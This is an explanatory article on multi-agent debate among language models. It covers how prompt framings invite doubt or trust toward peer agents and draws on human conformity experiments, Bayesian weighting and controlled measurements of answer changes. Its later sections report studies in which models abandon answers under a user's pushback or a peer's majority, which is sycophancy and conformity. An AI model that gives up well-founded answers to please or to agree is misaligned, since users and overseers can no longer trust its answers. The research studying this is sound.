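# Doubt and trust toward other agents' answers in language model debate

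## What happens when language models debate, and how can a prompt invite doubt or trust?

Multi-agent debate is a method for getting better answers out of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several instances of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers, and answer again, usually for a fixed number of rounds. Researchers call each instance an agent, and the other agents are its peers. Reading its peers' working is meant to help an agent notice its own mistakes, but an agent that was right may give up its answer because the others gave a different one.

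All of an agent's information about its peers comes from the prompt, the text that a model receives before it writes. The prompt contains the peers' answers and arguments, but experimenters can add other text, such as an instruction to look for mistakes or a note that the peers have done well so far. A framing is anything in the prompt, other than the peers' answers and arguments, that bears on how the agent should treat them. A doubt framing lowers the weight that the agent should give to its peers, and a trust framing raises it.

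### The standard debate

Many experiments follow, with small changes, the procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Each agent first answers the question alone, before seeing any other agent's answer. We call this its initial answer. The agents are usually copies of one model, so their initial answers differ only because the model chooses its words partly at random.

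A script then adds all the other agents' responses, including their reasoning, to each agent's prompt, along with a request to answer again. In a conference version under the same title, Du, Li and colleagues (2024) print the wording for multiple-choice questions. It asks the agent to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice", examine its own solution and theirs, and give "an updated answer".

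The agents can then exchange their new responses and receive the same request again. Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds, counting the independent answers as round one. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, instead call the independent answers round 0, so their three-round debates contain four answers from each agent. If the agents still disagree at the end, the majority answer becomes the group's answer.

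Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, put the procedure into symbols, which in slightly simplified form are

$$y_{i,1} \sim a_i(x), \qquad R_t = \{y_{1,t-1}, \dots, y_{N,t-1}\}, \qquad y_{i,t} = D(x, R_t), \qquad y_{\text{group}} = V(y_{1,T}, \dots, y_{N,T}).$$

Agent $i$ draws its initial answer $y_{i,1}$ to the question $x$. $R_t$ collects the answers that all $N$ agents gave in the previous round, and $V$ is the majority vote after the last round $T$. $D$ is the whole step of reading the prompt and answering again. A framing changes $D$ but not $x$ or $R_t$. Experimenters can therefore study framings fairly cleanly by holding the question and the peers' messages fixed, changing one line of the prompt, and checking whether the answer changes. Many write the peers' messages themselves for this purpose.

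The procedure is still in use, although Zhu and colleagues report that its plain form often does worse than a simple vote over the initial answers. *When Order Matters* (2026) repeats the 2023 update request almost word for word, but has the agents speak in turn. The second speaker reads the first speaker's answer before giving its own, so only the first has an initial answer in the strict sense.

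### One question, three agents

Du and colleagues print a debate about a math problem that is small enough to follow by hand. Each face of a cube has a positive integer on it. Each corner is labeled with the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there, and the eight products add up to 1001. What is the sum of the six numbers on the faces? The options are A) 18, B) 13, C) 1001 and D) 31.

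The right answer is D. If the numbers on opposite faces are $a$ and $b$, $c$ and $d$, and $e$ and $f$, each corner's product uses one number from each pair, so the eight products add up to $(a+b)(c+d)(e+f)$. Since $1001 = 7 \times 11 \times 13$ and each bracket is at least 2, the brackets must be 7, 11 and 13 in some order, so the six numbers add up to 31.

In round one, agent 1 answered A, agent 2 answered C and agent 3 answered D. In round two all three answered D. Agent 3 kept its answer, while agents 1 and 2 each made a beneficial revision, a change from a wrong answer to the correct one. Agent 3 could easily have switched to 18, since both its peers disagreed with it, and that would have been a harmful revision, a change from the correct answer to a wrong one. Agent 1 could have dropped 18 for agent 2's 1001 and been no better off. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues,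 2026) counts such moves from one wrong answer to another separately, which makes sense because they leave the number of correct answers unchanged but can make the group look more united. Keeping an answer can also be good, as it was for agent 3, or bad, as it would be for an agent that kept 18 after reading the proof above.

An agent can change its answer to one that none of its peers gave. In another of Du and colleagues' examples, three agents had to work out 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26 and first answered 236, −214 and 210. In the next round, all three gave the correct answer, 160, which they could not have copied from each other's first answers.

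The same paper includes a debate with a real harmful revision, in which an agent changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Two agents were given a problem about five workers who have an order for 400 toys and are 20 short after a ten-hour shift. Two of the workers make 6 toys an hour each and two make 4, and the agents had to find the fifth worker's hourly rate. The five made 380 toys and the four account for 200 of them, so the fifth makes 18 an hour. One agent answered 22, then 7, then 3.6. The other answered 2, then 18, then 3.6. The debate ended in a unanimous wrong answer, although neither agent had seen 3.6 in the other's messages before writing it.

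### Four ways to invite doubt or trust

A prompt can invite doubt or trust through a direct instruction, a tone or role, a history of the peers' earlier answers, or a description of where an answer comes from. The lines in the following table are invented rather than taken from any study.

| Kind of framing | Invented line that invites doubt | Invented line that invites trust |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | "Assume that each solution below contains an error, and look for it." | "Work towards an answer that everyone can accept." |
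| Tone or role | "You are the sceptic in this group." | "You are a friendly colleague who looks for common ground." |
| History of earlier answers | "Earlier question: 7 × 8. Agent 2 answered 54. Agent 3 answered 54." | "Earlier question: 7 × 8. Agent 2 answered 56. Agent 3 answered 56." |
| Description of the source | "Agent 3 often gets questions like this wrong." | "Agent 3 rarely gets questions like this wrong." |

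Direct instructions go back to the beginning of the field. Du and colleagues noted in 2023 that prompts that made agents more "stubborn" led to longer debates and better final answers. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) uses a much stricter instruction. The agent must rederive the key steps before reading its peers' answers, and may then consider an objection only if it identifies a specific number, formula or factual claim that is wrong. The template is slightly at odds with this instruction because it puts the peers' responses first, so they are already part of the model's input when it reaches the instruction to work alone.

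It is not always obvious whose answer an instruction casts doubt on. The main prompt in *When Debate Helps* (2026) has the agent verify its own previous answer against its peers' answers and write a short note on the agreement or disagreement that matters most for correctness. Taken literally, this has the agent question its own answer at least as much as its peers' answers. It could be called a doubt framing only in the loose sense that it discourages the agent from accepting answers without reading them.

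A prompt can also invite doubt or trust less directly, through its tone. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had agents discuss opinion questions under a friendly instruction (seek common ground, concede when the other side has a point), a hostile one (stress-test each position, avoid agreeing without a substantive reason), or no instruction about tone. The hostile version is close to a direct instruction, and the two differ only in degree. Roles can have a similar effect. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), one agent plays a skeptic who challenges weak reasoning and searches for inconsistencies, while another plays a synthesizer who combines the debate into one answer. But a role counts as a framing only if it suggests how an agent should treat its peers. Du and colleagues had agents behave like a professor, a doctor or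 a mathematician, which gave each agent an identity without indicating what it should make of the others.

A prompt can also invite doubt or trust by showing an agent its peers' past answers, without telling it what to think of them. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) test this in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, a study modelled on Solomon Asch's experiments with human groups. They show an agent earlier rounds of discussion in which six scripted peers gave their answers. In their Trust protocol, the peers were right in the earlier rounds but are wrong on the current question. In their Doubt protocol, the reverse is true. Both protocols are designed so that judging the peers by their past is a mistake. The agent never learns which of the earlier answers were correct, so it has to work out for itself whether to trust or doubt the peers.

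A prompt can tell an agent how reliable a peer is by describing the peer. Batra and colleagues introduce the peer as a tenured professor in the field or as an ordinary member of the general public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The agent can only believe or disbelieve a stated track record, whereas it could check the earlier answers in a history.

These experiments have no clearly neutral baseline. The standard update request already presents the peers' reasoning as "advice", which one is expected to take into account. Du and colleagues also found their agents rather "agreeable" without further encouragement, and suspected that the cause was the training that teaches models to follow instructions and produce what human raters like. In a small test on exam questions, they found that a 7-billion-parameter Llama model reached consensus after debate 74.3% of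 the time without such training and 100% of the time with it. This is suggestive at best, since a model without that training may simply be bad at following the request to debate. In Qian's experiments, between 64.7% and 92.4% of the replies reported strong agreement with the peer when the prompt contained no instruction about tone, though some of that must come from models that already shared an opinion. So when an experimenter reports that a doubt framing made agents hold on to their answers, the comparison is with a baseline that may itself lean towards trust, and different papers use different baselines.

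### Why a changed answer is hard to read

Agent 1 could have changed its answer from 18 to 31 for several reasons. It may have read agent 3's factorisation, noticed that it had left out the 13 (7 + 11 = 18), and corrected itself. Or it may have adopted the answer without following the argument, because agent 3 sounded surer than agent 2. In a debate where both peers had answered D, it might have switched simply because they outnumbered it. Or the peers may have had no influence, and agent 1 would have reached 31 on a second attempt alone. In each case, the experimenter sees the same change from A to D.

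The first case is re-evaluation, which means revising or keeping an answer in response to the available evidence and arguments. An agent that adopts the group's answer because the group holds it shows conformity. Deferring to a single confident peer is closely related. To find out whether an answer would have changed anyway, experimenters need a no-peer control, a matched run in which the agent answers again without seeing any peer's answer. In Hao and colleagues' main experiment, agents changed 37% of their answers to disputed questions even without peers, and *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes the gains from its debates to the repeated attempts rather than to the peers.

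Agent 1's correct final answer is weak evidence of why it chose that answer because, as Batra and colleagues point out, adopting a correct peer's answer and deferring to a confident peer earn the same score. The agent's own account is not much better. In the debate about the toys, the second agent began its last message by agreeing with its peer's latest solution, which was 7, and then answered 3.6. Qian found a milder gap between stated agreement and actual answers across whole debates. A change of tone shifted how much agreement the agents expressed far more than it shifted their answers.

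Framings make the difficulty worse because they can affect several of these causes at once. If a doubt framing halves the number of revisions, we can't tell from the count alone whether it stopped agents from going along with the group or from learning from their peers. Counting harmful and beneficial revisions separately helps a good deal, but an agent that makes a beneficial revision under the doubt framing might have made it without seeing its peers' answers.

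## When should an agent follow its peers?

To judge whether an agent was wrong to revise its answer, we need some idea of what a sensible agent would have done with the same messages. Often it would have followed the majority. If three classmates who are usually good at algebra all get 31 and a fourth gets 18, the fourth has reason to suspect a mistake in their own work even before reading the others' working. Other people's answers are evidence, and that evidence is stronger when those people are often right and worked separately.

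In the 1950s, psychologists began to separate good reasons for following a group from bad ones, and language model researchers have borrowed some of their experiments.

### Asch's lines

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes an experiment in which a group of male students took turns saying aloud which of three lines was the same length as another line. All but one of them were working for the experimenter. On 12 of the 18 trials, these accomplices gave the same wrong answer, which was off by between 0.75 and 1.75 inches. The remaining student sat next to last, so he heard nearly all of their answers before giving his own.

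The 123 students in this position answered wrongly on 36.8% of the 12 trials. A control group of 37, who wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's, erred on 0.7%. The majority had a large effect, but most answers were still correct. Of the 123 students, 24% never erred and 27% erred on eight or more trials.

Asch (1955) varied the size of the majority in *Opinions and Social Pressure*. Students erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and larger majorities of up to fifteen added little. One truthful partner cut errors to a quarter of their usual number. Even a dissenter whose answer was further from the truth than the majority's brought the error rate down to 9%. A count of votes can't explain this, since one dissenter hardly changes the count. Perhaps the dissenter showed students that people in the room could be wrong, or perhaps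 students found it easier to disagree when they weren't alone.

In interviews afterwards, the students gave quite different reasons for the same error. Some had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the others were right. Some went along so as not to spoil the experimenter's results. Many suspected that the others were "sheep" following the first speaker, but went along anyway.

### Evidence and approval

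In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard gave names to two of these reasons. Informational influence is influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is influence to conform to another's positive expectations, which are expectations that lead to good feelings when met and alienation when not.

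In a repeat of Asch's experiment, three other people appeared to give each student wrong answers on 24 trials. Students who sat face to face with these accomplices of the experimenters made 7.08 errors on average. Students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button made 5.92. A third set also sat behind partitions, but the experimenters told them they belonged to a group and that the five most accurate of twenty groups would win theatre tickets. These students made 12.47 errors on average, or about one for every two misleading trials.

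The last result is the most striking because the prize was for accuracy and the students had learned nothing new about how well the others could see. Seven of the fifteen mentioned feeling obligated to the group, and nobody did in the partition condition without a prize. It is harder to say how much of the 5.92 came from informational influence. Deutsch and Gerard point out that people judging alone make far fewer errors, but they took that comparison from Asch. They also admit that many of their students hadn't realised they were anonymous.

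In another of their variations, some students wrote their own judgment on paper before they saw the others'. They made 1.37 to 2.52 errors, depending on the seating and on whether they had to sign and hand in the sheet, compared with 3.90 for students who wrote on an erasable pad. Like agents with an initial answer in a language model debate, these students had committed themselves before they saw any disagreement, which makes them a better human comparison than Asch's subjects.

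Herbert Kelman asked whether people who give way have really changed their minds. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) describes his doctoral experiment, published in 1953, in which schoolchildren heard a talk about comic books that contradicted their views and then wrote essays. Strong encouragement and an assured reward produced the most public compliance, in the form of essays agreeing with the speaker. But private acceptance, measured as attitude change on a separate questionnaire, was greatest among children who had been freer to write what they liked.

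Kelman soon found this two-way distinction too coarse. Religious converts, for example, may sincerely hold new beliefs that still depend on outside support. He therefore distinguished compliance (accepting influence to gain a reward or approval), identification (accepting it to maintain a valued relationship) and internalization (accepting it because the new view fits one's own values). In a 1958 experiment, students heard one of several recorded speakers and then filled in three questionnaires. When the speaker's power came from control over rewards, students expressed changed attitudes only under the speaker's surveillance, but when it came from credibility, they did so with or without surveillance.

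### What carries over to a language model

The idea of informational influence applies fairly easily to language models. A peer's answer can be evidence about the truth whether its reader is a student or a program, and the same rules of probability determine how much weight it deserves. Deutsch and Gerard themselves considered influence from a machine. They thought that someone may well change their mind after learning that a trusted measuring instrument disagrees with them, and that this could hardly be called normative influence.

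Normative influence is only an analogy. Its definition depends on feelings of approval and alienation, which we needn't assume an agent in a debate has, and the agent won't have to deal with its peers afterwards. Its training may still make its answers agreeable, as Du and colleagues suspected. If a line about teamwork made agents revise more often without telling them anything about their peers' accuracy, the pattern would resemble the one with the theatre tickets, but the cause could be different. Experimenters can still use the same method of changing only the social setting.

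The distinction between public and private opinion partly carries over to language models. Kelman could give his subjects a second questionnaire out of the speaker's sight. An experimenter can ask an agent again in a prompt that promises no peer will see the answer, or measure the probability the model gives each option before it writes one, but neither method quite captures a private opinion. Internalization in Kelman's sense, a lasting change that shows up in new situations, has no counterpart in an ordinary debate, because the model's parameters stay fixed and the influence disappears once the debate is no longer in the prompt.

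### How far should the agent move?

Bayes' rule formalizes the informational part. The probability of a hypothesis after seeing evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose a question has $k$ options, all equally likely at first. The agent is right with probability $p$ and has answered $a$. Each of $m$ peers is right with probability $q$, and all of them have answered $b$. Suppose also that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options, and that the agents err independently. Then

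$$P(a) \propto p\left(\frac{1-q}{k-1}\right)^{m}, \qquad P(b) \propto \frac{1-p}{k-1}\,q^{m}, \qquad P(\text{each other option}) \propto \frac{1-p}{k-1}\left(\frac{1-q}{k-1}\right)^{m}.$$

In the first expression, the agent is right and every peer has made the same mistake. In the second, the agent is wrong and every peer is right. In the third, the agent and all its peers are wrong.

In this example, a question has four options, an agent is right 60% of the time, and its three peers agree on a different answer. The agent picks each wrong option with probability 0.4 / 3 = 0.1333. The peers' accuracy and independence vary across the rows below. Each option's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all four weights, including those of the two options nobody chose.

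| The three peers | Weight of the agent's answer | Weight of the peers' answer | Weight of each other option | Agent's answer | Peers' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 60% of the time | 0.6 × 0.1333³ = 0.00142 | 0.1333 × 0.6³ = 0.0288 | 0.1333 × 0.1333³ = 0.00032 | 5% | 93% |
| Copies of one answer, right 60% of the time | 0.6 × 0.1333 = 0.08 | 0.1333 × 0.6 = 0.08 | 0.1333 × 0.1333 = 0.0178 | 41% | 41% |
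| Independent, at chance (25%) | 0.6 × 0.25³ = 0.00938 | 0.1333 × 0.25³ = 0.00208 | 0.1333 × 0.25³ = 0.00208 | 60% | 13% |
| Independent, right 10% of the time | 0.6 × 0.3³ = 0.0162 | 0.1333 × 0.1³ = 0.00013 | 0.1333 × 0.3³ = 0.0036 | 69% | 1% |

In the first row, the agent should switch, and it would be unfair to call that conformity. In the second row, the other peers copied the first peer's answer, so their agreement adds no evidence. That leaves one peer who is as reliable as the agent, so the agent has no reason to prefer either answer. Peers that answer at chance shouldn't change the agent's confidence in its own answer. Peers that are right only 10% of the time do worse than chance, so their choice of $b$ is evidence against $b$ and makes the agent's own answer more likely.

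Dividing the second expression by the first shows where the turning point lies:

$$\frac{P(b)}{P(a)} = \frac{1-p}{(k-1)\,p}\left(\frac{(k-1)\,q}{1-q}\right)^{m}.$$

Each independent peer multiplies the odds by the term in the large brackets, which is above 1 if $q$ is above $1/k$ and below 1 if $q$ is below $1/k$. With four options, a peer's answer is evidence for that answer as long as the peer is right more than 25% of the time.

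Asch's students look better in this light. People judging the lines alone were right 99.3% of the time. If their errors were split evenly between the two wrong lines, a student facing two honest, independent and equally accurate opponents should have considered their answer about 280 times as likely to be right as the student's own. Yet students yielded to two opponents only 13.6% of the time. They may have trusted their own eyes more than other people's, and those who suspected the others of copying had a sound reason to discount their agreement.

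### When peers share their mistakes

Copies of one model can give correlated answers because they learned from the same text, and reading one another's messages can increase that correlation. Their errors may also concentrate on one wrong option. Suppose that the three peers in the first row still work separately and are right 60% of the time, but choose option $b$ whenever they are wrong. The agent's answer then has a weight of 0.6 × 0.4³ = 0.0384, the peers' answer has 0.1333 × 0.6³ = 0.0288, and each of the other two options has 0.1333 × 0.4³ = 0.0085. Dividing by the total weight gives the agent's answer a 46% chance of being correct and the peers' answer 34%, so the agent should keep its answer even though each peer is as accurate as it is.

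Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, build a Bayesian account of how a language model might actually respond. They suppose that a model infers an underlying concept $\theta$ from the text in front of it and answers accordingly. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that it gives response $z$ to question $x$ after reading responses $z_1, \dots, z_n$ is

$$P(z \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto \sum_{\theta} P(z \mid \theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)\,\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta).$$

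Without the final product, the formula describes how the model would answer alone. The product represents how the other responses skew that answer, with one factor for each response. A model that followed the formula would therefore count three copied answers as three independent pieces of evidence, the error described in the second row of the table. Estornell and Liu prove that as similar responses accumulate, the concept behind them comes to determine the next answer in place of the question. They also prove that expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. One of their remedies passes only a varied subset of the responses to the next round. The theorems assume that the question and the responses affect the answer only through the inferred concept. This is a strong assumption, so experiments are still needed to show how closely real models follow the formula.

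### What a framing claims

An agent that is trying to be right should treat a framing as a claim about its peers' accuracy and independence. A good track record raises $q$, and a bad one lowers it. If the agent is told that all three peers relied on the same source, it should count their answers as closer to one piece of evidence than three. A request to find an answer that everyone can accept contains no explicit claim about accuracy or independence, so it should influence the agent only if it implies that the peers are worth agreeing with.

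Doubt about peers is often a weaker reason to reject their answer than it seems. Peers that are "often wrong" may be wrong 60% of the time, but if three independent peers like this agree on one of four options, the probability that their answer is right still rises to 55%, and the probability that the agent's is right falls to 31%. The agent should switch as long as each peer is right more than about 36% of the time. If each is right between 25% and 36% of the time, their agreement makes their answer more likely, but the agent's own answer is still more likely to be right. The agent should treat the peers' choice as evidence against an answer only if they do worse than chance. A few earlier mistakes seldom establish this, since someone guessing among four options gets five in a row wrong about a quarter of the time.

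An instruction to look for errors in the peers' reasoning has a different effect, because it leads the agent to collect more evidence. In the example of the copied answers, the agent's answer and the peers' answer $b$ each had a 41% probability of being right. If the agent checks the argument for $b$, and such checks pass 90% of arguments for right answers and 10% of arguments for wrong ones, then a pass raises the probability of $b$ to 86%. A failure lowers it to 7% and raises the probability of the agent's own answer to 64%. A doubt framing that led to such checks would produce more revisions on some questions and fewer on others.

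### Three tests of re-evaluation

The first test is that the agent would not have changed its answer without its peers. An experimenter can rarely establish this for a single revision, because a model's answers vary from run to run, but a no-peer control can measure the average effect. If agents change 30 of 100 answers alone and 50 after reading their peers' answers, the peers account for a net 20 changes. An agent that reconsiders alone may be reasoning well, but its change doesn't show how it treats other agents.

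A change that passes the first test may still be conformity, so the second test is whether it depends on the quality of the evidence. An experimenter can keep the peers' answer, number and tone fixed and replace a sound argument with a flawed one, or state that two of the three peers copied the third. An agent that re-evaluates should revise less often in both cases. It may also respond to the number of peers, and should if they are independent (see the first row of the table). A sign of conformity is giving the three answers the weight of independent ones even after learning that two are copies. The same test applies when an agent keeps its answer. If it does so regardless of how good the opposing argument is, it hasn't re-evaluated anything.

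The third test is whether the agent's internal state agrees with its statement. One measurement is the adoption margin, the log-probability the model gives to the peer's answer minus the one it gives to its own previous answer. The natural logarithm of the Bayesian odds gives a target for this margin, which is about 3.0 in the first row of the table, 0 in the second, −1.5 in the third and −4.8 in the fourth. The target is rough, because the probability of writing an answer need not equal the model's confidence that the answer is right. Still, an agent that writes $b$ while its internal measurements favour $a$ may be going along with its peer without believing the answer, like the student who didn't want to spoil the results.

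However, agreement between the two doesn't rule out conformity. The students who decided at once that they were wrong and the majority was right presumably meant what they said. An agent could likewise come to favour its peers' answer internally just because three of them gave it, and it would then pass the third test but fail the second.

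## How many answers would change without any peers?

A language model may give different answers when asked the same question twice, even without peers. These changes may be common, and they may not improve the answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggle to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their accuracy sometimes falls when they try. Hao and colleagues cite this finding as their reason for adding a no-peer control to a debate.

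### Three second answers from one first answer

Hao and colleagues gave 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with subjects from law to physics, to five agents, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o running at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At 0 a model should always pick the most likely word and so produce the same output each time, but in practice the output often varies. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's programs still varied at temperature 0, and lists rounding in the hardware's arithmetic among the possible causes. The five agents disagreed on 1,048 questions. Eight of these have no second-round data, which leaves 1,040 questions, or 5,200 agent-question pairs.

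Each agent then answered the disputed question again under three conditions. The three calls were separate and ran in parallel from the agent's initial answer, so what it wrote in one condition couldn't affect another. In the reflection condition, the no-peer control, the prompt contained the question, the options, the agent's own earlier answer and a request to reconsider. The answers-only condition added the four peers' answers, and the full-reasoning condition also added their reasoning. None of the prompts mentioned a majority or the peers' reliability.

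Hao and colleagues sort the pairs into five categories by comparing the three new answers with the initial one.

| Category | What the agent did | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration instability | Changed its answer under reflection | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Strict conformity | Kept its answer under reflection, but switched to a peer's answer after seeing answers only | 960 | 18.5% |
| Reasoning-only peer adoption | Kept its answer in both of those conditions, but switched to a peer's answer after seeing the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
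| Stable | Kept its answer in all three conditions | 1,687 | 32.4% |
| Other | Kept its answer under reflection, but later moved to an answer that no peer had given | 143 | 2.8% |

The names describe patterns of answers and don't settle why an agent changed, so some cases of "strict conformity" may really be re-evaluation.

### Working through the counts

With no new information, the agents changed 1,923 of 5,200 answers. The other 3,277 pairs passed the no-peer control, and Hao and colleagues use them as the denominator of their main measure:

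$$\text{strict-conformity rate} = \frac{960}{5{,}200 - 1{,}923} = \frac{960}{3{,}277} = 29.3\%.$$

The results were similar on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions. The agents disagreed on 105 of them. They changed 39% of their answers to those 105 questions under reflection, and had a strict-conformity rate of 29.2%.

Agents changed 2,436 answers (47%) after reading their peers' answers. In 1,342 of these cases (55%), the same agent also changed its answer to the same question under reflection, though not always to the same new answer. Without the reflection condition, an experimenter could easily have attributed these changes to the peers too. Another 960 changes (39%) meet the definition of strict conformity. In the remaining 134, the agent kept its answer under reflection but, after reading its peers' answers, switched to one that none of them had given.

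Subtracting the changes agents made without seeing their peers' answers gives a smaller estimate of the peers' influence. Agents changed their answers 2,436 times when they saw their peers' answers and 1,923 times when they didn't, a net increase of 513, or about 10 for every 100 pairs. This is only about half the number of strict-conformity cases, because the 1,094 pairs in which the agent changed its answer only when it saw its peers' answers are partly offset by 581 in which it changed only when it didn't. In some of those 581 pairs, the peers probably agreed with the agent, which is a good reason to keep an answer. In others, the two calls may have differed by chance.

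### Other models have very different baselines

Hao and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its disputed MMLU-Pro answers under reflection, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. These rates aren't entirely comparable because the disputed questions differed between models. Copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 questions, and copies of Qwen3-Plus on 337. Still, no plausible difference between the questions justifies using one model's baseline for another. Even for GPT-4o alone, the rate varied from 24% in history to 47% in mathematics.

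Qwen3-Plus is the oddest case, changing 74% of its answers when it reconsidered alone but only 48% when it could see its peers' answers. Hao and colleagues suggest that the peers' answers narrowed the range of answers from a model that is very unstable when asked to think again. Subtracting one rate from the other would imply that peers prevented about 26 changes per 100 pairs. But in the roughly 437 pairs where Qwen3-Plus kept its answer when reconsidering alone, it adopted a peer's answer in 169, a strict-conformity rate of 39%. The rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 22% (136 of 621). Both measures are needed to avoid a misleading picture, because peers made Qwen3-Plus steadier on average, yet it abandoned its stable answers for a peer's more often than either other model did.

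### A request to reconsider invites doubt

The baseline also depends on how the experimenter asks for the second answer. Hao and colleagues tested this on all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, with three initial answers to each. They showed GPT-4o each initial answer and, in otherwise identical prompts, asked it either to "answer this question again" or to "reconsider this question". GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers after the neutral request and 16.7% after the request to reconsider. The 95% interval for the difference is 4.4 to 11.6 percentage points.

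A request to reconsider invites an agent to doubt its answer, because people seldom ask someone to reconsider an answer they are happy with, even though the request contains no evidence that the answer is wrong. In a debate, this could favor the peers' answers much as a trust framing does, since the agent gives less weight to its own. All three of Hao and colleagues' main conditions use the word "reconsider", so the wording doesn't bias the comparison between them in any obvious way, but it probably makes the 37% higher than it would be after a neutral request. The 16.7% can't replace the 37%, because it includes questions on which all the agents agreed.

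Stronger wording can produce far more changes. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban and colleagues challenged models' answers with that question and variants such as "Are you absolutely certain about that?" The models changed 46% of their answers on average, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026). The 2023 experiment had no matched control without the challenge, so an unknown share of those changes would have happened anyway.

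In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replay a conversation in which a model has already given an answer, add one line from the user, and ask for the answer again. Their control omits only the user's line, so it measures how often the answer changes without any pushback. In one set of tests, the models judged whether the narrators of 240 short moral stories had acted wrongly. Some of the added lines stated the opposite opinion, while others challenged the answer without offering an alternative. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5-mini's rate of change by 38 percentage points over the control, but a mild challenge raised it by only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opposing opinion raised the rate by 13 points and the mild challenge by 22.

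Across ten models, the ranking under a bare challenge was almost unrelated to the ranking under an opposing opinion (an average correlation of −0.01, where 1 would mean the same order). The two rankings were closer when the models had to answer yes or no, so the answer format also matters. The challenges and opinions came from a user rather than a peer, and concerned moral stories rather than exam questions. But a bare challenge resembles a strong request to reconsider, and an opposing opinion resembles a peer's answer, so the result is a reason not to use one to predict the effect of the other.

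Even instructions about the format of a reply can change how often a model gives in to an objection. Gupta and colleagues took the instruction to reply with only a letter out of the user's objection and put it in the original question. On the same 36 questions, one small model then gave in 19 percentage points more often, and a second gave in 8 points less often. The two versions of the instruction also differed slightly in wording, so position may not be the whole cause. Experiments on framing should therefore keep the rest of the prompt identical in both conditions, including routine instructions.

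### Prompt wording, group size and temperature

In an appendix, Hao and colleagues vary other features of their own experiment on GPQA-Diamond.

| Setting | Changed under reflection | Strict-conformity rate |
|---|---|---|
| Main setting: 5 agents, temperature 0 | 39.2% | 29.2% |
| Peers' answers in shuffled order | 39.8% | 27.2% |
| Reworded prompt | 34.6% | 25.6% |
| 3 agents | 42.2% | 20.8% |
| 7 agents | 39.0% | 25.9% |
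| 9 agents | 37.5% | 28.6% |
| 11 agents | 38.5% | 32.6% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 45.8% | 25.9% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 47.3% | 27.0% |

Most of these differences deserve little weight. The number of peers can't influence an agent that doesn't see them, yet the reflection rate still varies between 37.5% and 42.2% as the group grows. That variation must come from chance and from groups of different sizes disputing different questions. The strict-conformity rate in the main setting has a 95% interval from 24% to 34%, which covers every other rate in that column except the one for three agents. An agent in a group of three has only two peers, so it has fewer answers to adopt.

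Temperature has a clearer effect. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the rate of changed answers under reflection by 8 percentage points but barely changed the strict-conformity rate. This is encouraging because a good control should account for randomness unrelated to peers.

### The agent's own earlier answer

A no-peer control of this kind differs from asking again from scratch, because the prompt includes the agent's earlier answer. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o the GPQA-Diamond questions from scratch, 22.4% of pairs of answers disagreed. When they showed it an earlier answer and neutrally asked again, it gave a different answer only 8.8% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), likewise found that a model is more confident in its initial answer when it can see it.

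An agent seems more likely to keep its earlier answer if it also sees the reasoning. Huang and Zhang planted answers that a model gave only occasionally when asked afresh, then measured how often it abandoned them without being challenged. The model abandoned a bare verdict about half as often as fresh answers would have differed from it, and a verdict with a written justification only 37% to 40% as often. Hao and colleagues show an agent its earlier answer without the reasoning, whereas the standard debate keeps both in the prompt. The 37% that Hao and colleagues report may therefore overstate how often agents in a standard debate would change their minds alone.

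Revisions are even harder to interpret when the agents are copies of one model. Suppose a model answers D in 80% of fresh attempts and A in 20%. An agent that starts with A will usually have peers that answered D. If it then switches to D, it may have followed the majority, or it may only have returned to the answer it usually gives. Huang and Zhang observed the second pattern in arithmetic tests where no user had challenged the model's answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned its less usual answers 27 percentage points more often than its more usual ones. An experimenter who compared such an agent only with its peers could mistake this pattern for conformity.

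### A full debate without peers

Batra and colleagues use a different control, a reflection condition in which the agents go through as many rounds as in the debate but see only their own previous responses. The debate condition follows the standard procedure, with three copies of one model. The main runs have three rounds after the initial answer, and runs on a subset of 600 questions have twelve.

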